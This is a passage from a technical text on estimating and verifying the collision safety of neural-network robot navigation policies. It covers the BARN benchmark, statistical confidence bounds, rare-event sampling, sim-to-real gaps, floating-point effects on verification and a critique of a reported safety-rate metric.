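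1. Simulate random disturbances and calculate the robustness of each run.
2. Train the model to generate disturbances that lead to a given robustness.
3. Ask it for lower robustness than most runs so far, simulate what it generates, and add the results to the training data.
4. Repeat until most of the generated runs fail.

On a simple test problem, telling the model the robustness of each run halved the number of rounds.

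The best measurements come from self-driving cars. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) drew over 1,000 failures per scenario from a diffusion model and compared them with failures from random simulation. The model covered 80 percent of the true range of failures. The cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the worst runs, produced too many failures of a rare kind and too few of others.

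*ADEPT* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate terrain and other surroundings that match the current weaknesses of a wheeled robot's policy. But it uses these environments to train the policy, not to measure how the finished policy fails.

### The BARN benchmark

Testers who write their own scenarios can't easily compare their results with anyone else's. The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) dataset provides a shared set of 300 simulated courses, each 5 m square. A cellular automaton generates them by filling grid cells at random, then repeatedly changing each cell according to its neighbours so that the filled cells clump into obstacles. The courses range from nearly empty to barely passable for the robot.

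An annual competition uses 50 further courses that the teams have not seen, with ten runs on each. All teams program the same robot, a Clearpath Jackal with a LiDAR and a top speed of 2 m/s. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, give the score for a run that reaches the goal without a collision:

s = OT / clip(AT, 2·OT, 8·OT)

AT is the actual time, and OT is the time the robot would need for the shortest route at top speed. "Clip" replaces any AT below 2·OT with 2·OT and any AT above 8·OT with 8·OT. A failed run scores zero. On a 10 m route, OT is 5 s, so a robot that arrives within 10 s scores 0.5, one that takes 20 s scores 0.25, and one that takes 40 s or more scores 0.125.

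In 2026, 17 teams entered the BARN Challenge. The winner, IN2BOT, scored 0.4975. No run can score more than 0.5, so IN2BOT must have completed at least 498 of its 500 runs. The leaderboard (BARN Challenge, 2026) also lists baseline programs of both kinds.

| Program | Type | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT, 2026 winner | Classical | 0.4975 |
| LiCS-KI, 2024 winner | Learned by imitation | 0.4762 |
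| LfLH baseline | Learned | 0.4354 |
| e2e baseline | Learned | 0.4083 |
| APPLR-DWA baseline | Classical planner, learned settings | 0.3052 |
| E-Band baseline | Classical | 0.2832 |
| DWA baselines | Classical | 0.1656 and 0.2047 |

The learned baselines clearly beat the classical ones, but the best classical entries beat both sets of baselines. For the second year in a row, every team in the physical finals used classical methods.

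Those finals took place in Vienna in June 2026, on three courses built from cardboard boxes with only a few centimetres of free space around the robot. Teams could adjust their software between runs, and the best three runs per course counted. IN2BOT succeeded in 7 of its 9 counted runs, EW-Glab in 5, Team Robo in 3 and the fourth team in none. Across all runs, IN2BOT and EW-Glab each succeeded in 7 of 18. Radio interference kept EW-Glab disconnected for most of its time on the last course, so its failures there are weak evidence about its planner.

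Each team also had one run per course before any adjustment, and only 1 of these 12 runs succeeded. Xiao and colleagues think classical methods win partly because people can understand and adjust them on the spot. This helps in a competition that allows adjustment, so the classical methods' win doesn't show that learned policies are less safe in a building where nobody adjusts anything.

Simulation scores also predicted the 2025 finals poorly. The winner had come seventh in simulation, according to that year's report, also titled *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025). That year, the robot could brush against a box without failing as long as the box did not move, which would violate every no-collision requirement defined earlier.

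BARN now tests navigation only around stationary obstacles. In 2026, the best score on its simulated courses with moving obstacles was 0.1236, and most teams had not prepared for those courses.

### Results that mislead

Some collisions found by a search are not the policy's fault. The search can place a pedestrian too close to the robot for any command to help, or start the robot in a state from which a collision is unavoidable. Jestel and colleagues' generators guarantee a passable route, which rules out blocked goals. Huck and colleagues did not count collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind. For other cases, the tester can replay the scenario with full braking from the start, or with a planner given the full scenario in advance. If either avoids the collision, the policy could have avoided it too.

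A long list of collisions may contain the same mistake many times. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions they found into up to nine types by direction, speed and whether the scanner had triggered. The learner found many more collisions than random behaviour did, but it found more types in only four of nine settings and fewer in one. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), cars arriving from one direction caused so many of the failures that a generative model did not capture those from other directions, and the researchers had to train a separate model for each direction.

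Clusters of failures can also show where a policy needs more training. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, 27 of 159 failures came from one shopping street in Zurich with trams and cyclists, and 19 from an evening walk in Paris. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) looks for features of the surroundings that are associated with a policy's failures, then generates similar places for retraining. After retraining, the tester needs new scenarios, since the policy may pass the old ones only because it has learned them.

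The same problem arises whenever test maps resemble training maps, as with the policy trained on sparse maps. BARN's 50 test courses are new, but teams have the program that generates such courses. A high score therefore shows that a robot can handle this kind of course, but not that it can handle cluttered rooms in general.

Coverage figures are easy to misread too. Suppose a tester divides pedestrian speed and distance into ten ranges each and tests 99 of the 100 combinations. The coverage is 99 percent, but the missing combination could account for half of the encounters in the actual building. The diffusion model for cars has 80 percent coverage, which measures how much of the range of failures it reproduces, not how likely a failure is. A tester also can't infer a collision rate from a directed search. If 300 of the search's 1,000 runs end in a collision, that number reflects how well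 the search found dangerous scenarios.

### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no violation, another method or simulator, wider search ranges, or more runs might still find one. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used requirements that simulated annealing, a standard search method, could violate in only 55 to 90 percent of its attempts, even though a violation existed for every requirement. At a 55 percent success rate, three independent attempts would all miss the violation 9 percent of the time.

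A tester can measure this weakness by planting a fault, such as by making the policy ignore one LiDAR beam, and counting how often the search finds a resulting collision. If the search usually misses the planted fault, finding no collisions with the original policy is only weak evidence that it is safe. The lowest score is also worth reporting. A closest approach of 40 cm is more reassuring than one of 1 cm, provided the tester searched hard for smaller distances.

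A search that favours dangerous scenarios can't measure how often the robot will collide in use, even if it finds every planted fault. To estimate that rate, the tester has to sample scenarios in proportion to how often they would occur in the building.

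## Estimating the probability of a collision from test runs

We can estimate a range for a robot's collision rate by testing it in conditions sampled at random from those in which it will work. The calculation doesn't require analyzing the network, so it works for policies of any size.

### When no run ends in a collision

As with random sensor readings, n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the collision rate. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

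p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the collision rate, 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 95 percent confidence level describes the test, not this particular policy. If the true collision rate were 1 percent or more, at most about one in twenty such tests would produce 300 runs without a collision.

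The first row uses the evidence from *FlashNav*'s five successful hardware runs. Establishing the last row's limit of 1 collision in 10,000 runs takes three weeks of non-stop driving if each run lasts a minute. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots making ten trips a day would have about one collision a day, which may be too many.

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) used this calculation in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* for small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory. They scored 300 simulated runs with random obstacles and took the lowest score. With 95 percent confidence, at least 99 percent of runs drawn the same way would score no lower. The physical robots then succeeded in all 40 runs, which on its own supports a failure rate below 7.2 percent.

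### When some runs do

If there are collisions, the tester can calculate an exact binomial interval, also known as a Clopper-Pearson interval. For 3 collisions in 300 runs, the lower end is the rate at which 3 or more collisions would have a probability of 2.5 percent. The upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would have that probability:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 44,850p²(1 − p)²⁹⁸ + 4,455,100p³(1 − p)²⁹⁷ = 0.025

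The result is an interval from 0.2 to 2.9 percent, although the observed rate is exactly 1 percent.

Tests with few runs give wide confidence intervals. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports Clopper-Pearson intervals for robot arms tested from 20 starting positions per task. If 18 of 20 runs succeed, the interval for the success rate is 68 to 99 percent.

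The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. If a tester plans 300 runs, sees one collision and then adds runs until the estimated collision rate is low enough, the result no longer has 95 percent confidence. A plan that allows one collision needs 473 runs to show with that confidence that the probability of a collision is at most 1 percent.

### Safe decisions and safe episodes

A policy that rarely makes an unsafe decision can still make one in many episodes. If 99.9 percent of decisions are safe and errors are independent, an episode of 300 decisions has a 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 percent, chance of containing no unsafe decision. For 99 percent of episodes to contain none, no more than about 1 decision in 30,000 could be unsafe.

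Errors are rarely independent, because a robot that misjudges a chair receives almost the same readings a tenth of a second later and will probably misjudge it again. Suppose each episode has 300 decisions and 0.1 percent of all decisions are unsafe. If the unsafe decisions completely filled a few episodes, 99.9 percent of episodes would be safe. If no episode had more than one, only 70 percent would be safe. The error rate per decision is the same in both cases, so the tester has to count unsafe episodes.

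The Robotarium study also has a result for single steps that does not apply to whole runs. Its simulator added a random error to each step, up to a limit that Akella and colleagues derived from 600 measurements on the robots. With 95 percent confidence, the limit covers the error in at least 99.5 percent of single steps. A run can last 200 steps, so if errors are independent, as few as 37 percent of runs that long might stay within the limit throughout. An error above the limit does not necessarily cause a collision.

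Runs can depend on one another too. Suppose a tester makes 30 runs in each of ten rooms, and one room in ten, on average, has a kind of table that the robot always hits. There is a 35 percent chance that none of the ten rooms has such a table. In that case, the tester would see 300 runs without a collision and report an upper limit of 1 percent on the collision rate, when the true rate is 10 percent. The limit should be based on the number of rooms, and ten rooms without a collision only support a limit of 26 percent.

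### Estimating rare collisions

Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, call events rare if their probability is around 1 in 1,000 or less, and note that plain random simulation is inefficient for them. A tester would need about a million runs to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10 percent of its value.

Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for this. Suppose a pedestrian steps out right in front of the robot in 1 of 1,000 trips. The tester makes 1,000 runs with such a pedestrian and 1,000 without. If 50 of the first group and none of the second end in a collision, the estimate is

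0.001 × 50/1,000 + 0.999 × 0/1,000 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000. The standard error is about 14 percent of that value, and plain sampling would need roughly a million runs to match it. The estimate relies on the figure of 1 in 1,000. If pedestrians step out twice as often, the collision rate from this cause doubles.

The greater danger is a kind of failure the tester did not think of. Suppose 1 in 2,000 ordinary trips leads past a glass door that the robot always hits. There is a 61 percent chance that none of the 1,000 ordinary runs includes the door. The tester would then report a collision rate of 1 in 20,000, with a misleadingly small standard error, while the true rate is about 1 in 1,800. An upper limit would be less misleading, because 1,000 ordinary runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate as high as 0.3 percent in ordinary trips. Failures found by a directed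 search can help the tester decide which conditions to simulate more often.

Subset simulation doesn't require the tester to name the dangerous conditions. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

1. Simulate 1,000 random runs and keep the 100 that came closest to an obstacle. Suppose they all came within 50 cm.
2. Make small random changes to these 100 to generate new runs, accepting changes in a way that preserves how likely each condition is in use. Discard any run that stays more than 50 cm away.
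3. When there are 1,000 runs again, keep the closest 100 and repeat with the new, smaller distance.
4. Stop when at least a tenth of the runs end in a collision, and multiply the fractions.

If the distances are 50, 25 and 10 cm, and a tenth of the runs in the last group collide, about 4,000 runs give an estimate of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) notes that the method needs no knowledge of the system beyond its inputs and outputs, so it suits a neural network.

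But if none of the first 100 runs involves a doorway, the later rounds may never include one, and the estimate then leaves out every collision there. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), which presents a method for systems with several separate failure regions, warns that too few samples per round can make the estimate substantially wrong. Repeating the whole procedure from new random runs reveals the problem if the results differ widely. Similar results don't rule it out, because every repetition may miss the same region.

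### Conformal bounds for new rooms

Conformal prediction, which Geng and colleagues used to bound perception errors, also works for whole runs. After 300 test runs, the chance that the next run passes closer to an obstacle than all of them is at most 1 in 301, because each of the 301 runs is equally likely to be the closest. This requires only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The 1 in 301 bound applies to the average over all the sets of 300 runs the tester might have drawn. The chance may be higher for a particular set, and its upper limit at 95 percent confidence is again 1 percent.

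A guarantee for a whole trip takes more data than one for a single moment. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), about a robot that balances on a ball, sets a separate limit on the error in an obstacle's predicted position for each future time step. A guarantee that covers all the steps at once requires dividing the permitted failure rate among them. With 20 steps and a total of 5 percent, each step gets 0.25 percent, which takes at least 399 recorded obstacle paths, compared with 19 for a single step at 5 percent.

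*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to rooms the robot has never seen. A pre-trained network draws boxes around chairs, and a conventional planner steers around the boxes. For each simulated calibration room, the researchers calculated how much the boxes had to grow to cover every chair from every sampled viewpoint. Growing them by 0.73 m was enough to guarantee safety in 85 percent of new rooms.

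The worst viewpoint matters because larger boxes change the robot's route, so it sees the chairs from other angles and a calibration based on the old route no longer applies. Dixit and colleagues also tried calibrating on the average over viewpoints, which enlarged the boxes by only 2 cm. In trials with a four-legged robot in 30 physical layouts, the worst-viewpoint version was safe in 27 (90 percent), while the average version hit a chair in half. The exact confidence interval for the worst-viewpoint version is 73 to 98 percent, so the trials are consistent with the guarantee of 85 percent but too few to confirm it. The method assumes that nothing in the room moves.

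Such guarantees are harder to make around people. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) notes that people move differently when the robot changes its plan, which breaks a guarantee based on earlier recordings. Some methods therefore adjust their limits while the robot drives. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), the prediction regions should miss a pedestrian at most 10 percent of the time, but they can temporarily miss more often when conditions differ from training.

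*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the long-run share of time steps in which the robot has too little clearance. A target of 1 percent would permit three such steps in every 300-step episode, so it does not limit the share of unsafe episodes. The bound also adds to the target the share of steps in which the robot overlooked a pedestrian or found no manoeuvre that passed its safety check. It includes a further term that shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With the formula's tuning constant set to 1, this term still adds 17 percentage points after 10,000 steps.

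### PAC-Bayes bounds from the training rooms

The binomial limit does not apply to the rooms in which a policy trained, because training selected the policy for doing well there. A PAC-Bayes bound corrects for this selection. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before training, the designer fixes a probability distribution P₀ over possible policies. Training then produces another distribution, P, and the robot draws its policy from P. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, show that with probability 1 − δ over the choice of N training rooms,

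collision rate in new rooms ≤ collision rate in training rooms + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training moved the distribution. A policy that needed a lot of adjustment to fit the training rooms gets a weaker guarantee.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot with two driven wheels and a constant speed of 2.5 m/s. Its depth sensor measures distances of up to 5 m along 20 rays across the front 120°. In each 5 s run, the robot drives through a field of 20 to 40 cylinders. The policy is much simpler than a deep network. It uses a weighted sum of the inverse distances, with one weight per ray, to determine how sharply the robot turns.

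The 50 candidate sets of weights were equally likely at first, so KL(P‖P₀) could not exceed ln 50, or 3.9. For δ = 1 percent, the square root is then at most 0.24 with 100 training rooms and 0.026 with 10,000. A tighter form of the bound gave the values below. The observed rates were measured in 100,000 new rooms.

| Training rooms | Guaranteed collision rate, at most | Observed collision rate |
|---|---|---|
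| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The bound held each time, and with 10,000 rooms it was close to the observed rate. Using more rooms mostly tightened the bound rather than improving the driving. A separate test would give a slightly lower limit but require additional rooms. For example, if 88 of 1,000 new rooms led to a collision, the exact binomial upper limit at 99 percent confidence would be about 11 percent.

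The bound is looser for more flexible policies. When Majumdar and colleagues let training adjust ten weights freely, the observed rate with 100 rooms fell to 7.5 percent, but the upper bound on it rose to 22.4 percent. A deep network has thousands of weights, so its bound could be much looser unless training starts from a good P₀. The bound also applies only to the average over policies drawn from P, so a single policy may do worse.

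### Combining simulated and physical runs

Physical runs are slow, and simulated ones may be wrong. Several recent methods use a small number of paired runs, in which the robot faces the same situation in reality and in simulation, to correct a large number of purely simulated ones:

estimate = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose 40 of 1,000 simulated runs end in a collision, and 100 paired runs produce 6 real collisions and 4 simulated ones. The estimated probability of a real collision is then 4 percent plus a correction of 2 percentage points, or 6 percent.

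The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) weights the simulated results to minimize the variance of the estimate. With unlimited simulations, that variance falls to 1 − ρ² times the variance from physical runs alone. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81 percent of the variance, and one of 0.3 removes only 9 percent.

In Luo and colleagues' test with real cars at intersections, ρ was 0.995 for the closest distance to another vehicle, and 138 paired drives gave as precise an average as 807 real drives alone. For a four-legged robot's speed errors, ρ was 0.07, and pairing barely reduced the number of real tests needed. They then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated one, which reduced the variance by 6 percent. They equate this with running 38 percent more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional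 to the number of tests, so about 6 percent more would have had the same effect.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tests a method on a robot arm that picks up objects, using 60 paired trials and at least 700 additional simulations. The method saved over 25 percent of the physical trials at a correlation of 0.72, over 20 percent at 0.59, and none when the correlation was close to zero. Its intervals are valid for small samples, unlike the simplest version of Luo and colleagues' intervals.

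Neither study measured collision rates, and these methods are limited when collisions are rare. If reality and simulation agree in all of 50 paired runs, they could still disagree in up to 5.8 percent of all runs, and adding simulations does not lower that limit. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of physical runs. Luo and colleagues restrict their method to averages and leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

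Testers can also choose the physical trials they expect to tell them the most. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways to select which camera angles, table heights and object positions to try within a budget of 100 trials. But trials selected for being informative are not a random sample, so the binomial formulas do not apply to them.

### Test runs have to resemble the robot's work

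All these bounds assume that the test situations come from the same distribution as the situations in use, or that the tester knows how to correct for the difference. Suppose a policy collides in 0.1 percent of trips through open halls and 10 percent of trips through narrow doorways. If 5 percent of the test trips go through doorways, the overall collision rate is 0.6 percent. In a building where 30 percent of trips go through doorways, the rate is 3.1 percent, and more test runs with the old mix would only estimate the 0.6 percent more precisely. In an extreme case, Jestel and colleagues' policy for sparse maps almost always collided in mazes.

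A tester who has separate collision rates for halls and doorways can easily recalculate the overall rate for a new building. This doesn't work for features the test left out, such as ramps.

Majumdar and colleagues also derived a bound that allows for a limited change in the distribution. In their example, the obstacles in the new rooms had radii that were 11 cm larger on average. With 10,000 training rooms, the bound guaranteed a collision rate of at most 18.5 percent, compared with 6.6 percent if nothing changed. The observed rate in the new rooms was 8.0 percent. The designer has to state in advance how large the change may be, which is hard to know for a building the robot has not yet entered.

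### Testing again after each retraining

A retrained network is a new policy, so collision-free runs by the old version do not count towards the upper limit on its collision probability. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. A policy that collides in 1 percent of its runs has a 4.9 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a collision. If a team trains and tests 20 versions with this collision rate, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent.

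The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5 percent among the tests. With ten planned tests, each gets 0.5 percent, and showing that the collision probability is below 1 percent then takes 528 collision-free runs instead of about 300. A team that doesn't know how many versions it will need can give the first test 2.5 percent and halve the share each time. The first version needs 368 collision-free runs, and each later one needs 69 more than the version before. Another option is to set aside a final test that nobody uses during development. If the team retrains after looking at the failures in that test, it needs a new one.

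Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers before one passed. They then ran the chosen controller in 20,000 random scenarios, which confirmed the result. This check is easy to run in a simulator but hardly possible on a physical robot.

### Compared with a formal proof

A policy that completes 300 test runs without a collision may still collide in almost 1 percent of trips, and all those collisions may happen at the same doorway. A journey proof rules out collisions from every starting state it covers. The proof doesn't depend on how often each of those states occurs, so it remains valid if the robot begins using the doorway more often.

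Test runs need no equations for the robot's motion or its sensor. Ivanov and colleagues' test drives, for example, included the reflective surfaces that their sensor model left out. Testing also works for networks that are too large for any proof covering the whole journey.

Some methods prove statements about probabilities. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* describes an algorithm that decides whether a neural policy's probability of failure is within a chosen upper bound. The result has no sampling error, but it depends on the probabilities in the model, which someone has to measure or assume.

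Tests can also check a proof's assumptions. Suppose a proof that the robot avoids collisions requires it to brake at 1 m/s² or more and measure distances to within 2 cm. If both conditions hold throughout 300 random trips, then with 95 percent confidence they fail in less than about 1 percent of trips, and the robot collides in less than about 1 percent too. Seeing no collisions in 300 trips would give the same limit without a proof. But braking strength depends little on the network's weights, so after retraining, the team can rerun the proof on a computer and may not need to repeat all the braking tests. The sensor tests are more likely to need repeating, because a retrained policy may take the robot past surfaces that it avoided before.

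## How far results carry over to the real robot

The physical robot may differ from the model used in a proof or simulation in what its sensors detect, how its wheels move it, and how its computer adds numbers.

### Obstacles missing from the scan

The hallway car crashed because shiny surfaces deflected its LiDAR beams. Glass causes a similar error, because most of the light passes through it and the LiDAR measures the distance to whatever is behind the glass. *Using Lidar Intensity for Robot Navigation* (2023) shows a map with free space where a glass wall stands. *TOPGN* (2024) uses the weak reflections from glass to detect it, but how well this works depends on the pane's tilt, material and thickness, and a robot using it can still hit very thin panes.

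Dark surfaces absorb much of the light, so the reflection from a distant black cabinet may be too weak to register. *Perception Simplex* (2022), a collision-avoidance design for cars, turns such limits into explicit assumptions. One is that every solid obstacle within range reflects enough light for the LiDAR to record it. Another is that the obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it:

width ≥ πψD/180

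A LiDAR can miss an obstacle that fits between two neighbouring beams, and the gap between beams grows with distance and with the angle between them. With beams 1° apart, an obstacle 5 m away must be at least 8.7 cm wide to be sure of being hit, so the LiDAR can miss a chair leg.

Many small robots have a LiDAR that scans at only one height. If it is 18 cm above the floor, its beams pass over the forks of a pallet truck and under a tabletop. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, compared simulated and physical runs in a room with tall cardboard boxes, which their LiDAR and camera could both detect easily. They note that tables and chairs have only narrow supports at the LiDAR's height, so their results may not apply to a furnished office.

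LiDARs that scan at several heights typically can't detect obstacles closer than about 50 cm. Amir and colleagues' collision queries concern obstacles less than 18.5 cm away. A robot with only such a sensor would never receive those readings, so a proof about them would not show that it avoids collisions.

### Slip, delay and a wrong position

Wheel slip changes the heading as well as the position. A robot that turns 2° too far and then drives 3 m ends up 10 cm to the side of the position the model predicts.

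Delay in processing the scan and starting the motors adds to the reaction time ε in the stopping-distance formula. The robot in the earlier example needed 0.20 m to stop with a reaction time of 0.1 s. If the delay adds 0.2 s, it needs 0.38 m.

The robot also has to estimate its own position to locate the goal. Kadian and colleagues checked these estimates with a measuring tape in 45 tests and found an average error of about 7 cm when the robot used LiDAR, and 40 cm when it used wheel rotation and motion sensors. Their goal region had a radius of 20 cm, so with the second method the robot could stop outside it while its software recorded an arrival. A position error mainly affects whether the robot reaches the goal if the policy avoids obstacles by LiDAR, but it can also cause a collision if the policy relies on a map and an estimated position, as in the journey benchmarks.

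### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Many verifiers ignore rounding on the robot's computer, which usually uses floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. The 64-bit format gives 1. Changing the order to 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

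Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding differences to find images that a network misclassified even though a complete verifier had ruled out misclassification. They tested five ways of computing the same network layer on CPUs and GPUs, and had to search for counterexamples separately for each because each rounds differently.

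Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built sums like the one above into an image classifier as hidden switches. With one switch, the classifier labelled 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, and none detected a switch set to a precision other than the verifier's own. Another switch responded to the order of addition. On the same graphics card, with the same software, accuracy was 0.11 percent when the network processed one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten together. All the verifiers detected this switch but missed a harder version, which none of the tested computers triggered.

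A team that trains its own policy is unlikely to plant a switch in it, so ordinary rounding matters more. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier on three normally trained image classifiers. The certifier guarantees that the class stays the same for all changes to an image up to a given size. In 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found cases where rounding broke this guarantee only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and none at the sizes people normally certify, 0.141 to 0.3. In 16-bit arithmetic, the cases found ranged from 0.0004 to 0.009.

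For LiDAR inputs in metres, 0.000002 is 0.002 mm and 0.009 is 9 mm. Navigation networks may round differently from image classifiers, but the comparison suggests that 32-bit rounding is a minor risk next to a 7 cm position error, while a 16-bit version is worth checking separately.

Murray also showed that the certifier cannot detect when rounding errors are large. After he added large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic, one network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images. For 24 of them, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. For the other two networks, the search refuted 2.5 and 7.9 percent of the certificates. Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error and still takes milliseconds per image.

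To save memory and power, engineers sometimes convert the network's weights to 8-bit integers. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) points out that a property of the original network may not hold for the converted one, so engineers have to verify the integer version. One advantage of integers is that their sums are the same in any order unless they overflow.

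File conversion can introduce further differences. *TorchLean* (2026) describes the usual process, in which engineers export the trained network to another format and the verifier reads the exported file, but the robot may run something else. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the common exchange format ONNX lacks the implementation details needed to verify the actual computation, so some researchers analyze the network's C code instead. The code that prepares the inputs can also differ. If the simulator reports 1 m for a beam that hits nothing but the robot's LiDAR software reports 0, the policy would treat open space as an obstacle.

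For a policy with few inputs, the most direct remedy is to test every possible input on the robot's own computer. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) makes this possible by first rounding the inputs to a limited set of values. Ten distances for each of the TurtleBot's seven beams, 12 goal directions and ten goal distances give 1.2 billion combinations. At a million per second, the test takes 20 minutes, and it requires no assumption about how the computer rounds its arithmetic. But readings in steps of 10 cm may be too coarse for driving near obstacles, and 24 beams would give far too many combinations to test.

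### VIA: a safety rate that did not register the collisions

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, published in May 2026, is one of the few studies that apply the same check in simulation and on a physical robot. Its method, VIA, first trains a policy, adding one penalty point for each time step the robot spends within 0.5 m of an obstacle. Training limits the average penalty over the worst 10 percent of episodes, rather than over all episodes.

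After training, VIA checks the states that the robot passed through on its recorded runs:

1. It assumes that every input to the network may be wrong by up to 0.01.
2. POLAR, the Taylor-model tool, computes guaranteed limits on the speed and turning rate that the network could output.
3. VIA takes the lowest, middle and highest value of each, which gives nine commands.
4. It simulates each command for one control period and checks that the robot stays more than 0.4 m from every obstacle.

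A state counts as safe if all nine commands pass, and the safety rate is the share of safe states. The check takes 2.5 s per state, or about 3.8 minutes for a whole run. The network's hidden layers have only 26 units, to keep POLAR's bounds tight.

The simulated TurtleBot3 drove among eight cylinders in a 10 m by 10 m arena. The table compares VIA with six other training methods. TD3 and TD7 have no safety constraint, SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO limit the average cost, and VIA and the remaining two limit the cost of the worst episodes. All values except the cost are percentages.

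| Method | Success | Collisions | Average cost | Safety rate, successful runs | Safety rate, collision runs | Safety rate, all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 76.7 | 15.0 | – | 98.9 | 85.2 | 98.4 |
| TD7 | 78.0 | 12.0 | – | 97.3 | 84.7 | 95.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0 | 36.0 | 3.52 | 97.4 | 86.4 | 94.3 |
| RCPO | 90.0 | 4.0 | 1.17 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 97.4 |
| WCSAC | 88.0 | 12.0 | 1.79 | 97.5 | 88.1 | 95.6 |
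| CVaR-CPO | 76.0 | 24.0 | 3.22 | 96.5 | 87.2 | 94.1 |
| VIA | 98.3 | 1.7 | 1.52 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 99.1 |

VIA did best on every measure except average cost. But the evaluation used only ten start-goal pairs, and the success rates varied by several points between training runs, so its lead over RCPO is uncertain.

VIA's developers argue that the safety rate reveals risks that average cost hides, since RCPO has the lowest cost but a lower safety rate than VIA. But the same table also gives reason to doubt the safety rate. TD3 has a higher safety rate than RCPO, 98.4 percent versus 97.4, although it collides almost four times as often. When VIA's training limited the average cost of the worst 50 percent of episodes instead of the worst 90 percent, the collision rate fell from 12 to 10 percent, but the safety rate also fell, from 98.7 to 97.6 percent.

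The developers then ran VIA's policy on a Clearpath Jackal in a laboratory laid out like the simulation.

| Measure | Simulation | Jackal, 500 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collisions | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, successful runs | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Safety rate, collision runs | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| Safety rate, all states | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Range of possible speeds | 0.019 m/s | 0.020 m/s |
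| Range of possible turning rates | 0.087 rad/s | 0.099 rad/s |

The Jackal collided in 40 of the 500 trials, nearly five times the simulated rate, yet its safety rate was slightly higher than in simulation. The developers conclude that the policy keeps its safety margins in the real world. A simpler explanation is that collisions barely affect the safety rate. A run has about 90 states, and most of them are harmless even if the run ends in a crash, so collision runs still score 91.0 percent. If all runs are equally long, raising the share of collisions from 1.7 to 8.0 percent lowers the overall safety rate by only about half a percentage point, which slightly better scores in successful runs can offset.

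The check also omits the likely causes of the extra collisions. The developers mention sensor noise and actuation delays, but the check assumes the robot carries out each command exactly as the motion model predicts. Its 0.01 input error matches a noise setting from training rather than a measurement of the Jackal's sensors. The similar ranges of speeds and turning rates therefore show that the network remained equally sensitive to small input errors, but they don't show that the robot moved as predicted.

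The developers call the collision check a sampled test, "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". POLAR's limits on the commands are guaranteed, but the check samples only nine commands and could miss a dangerous one between them. It also covers only one control period from states the robot has already visited. The measure would be more informative if it counted runs in which every state passes, rather than individual states that pass.

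### Policies that slid along walls

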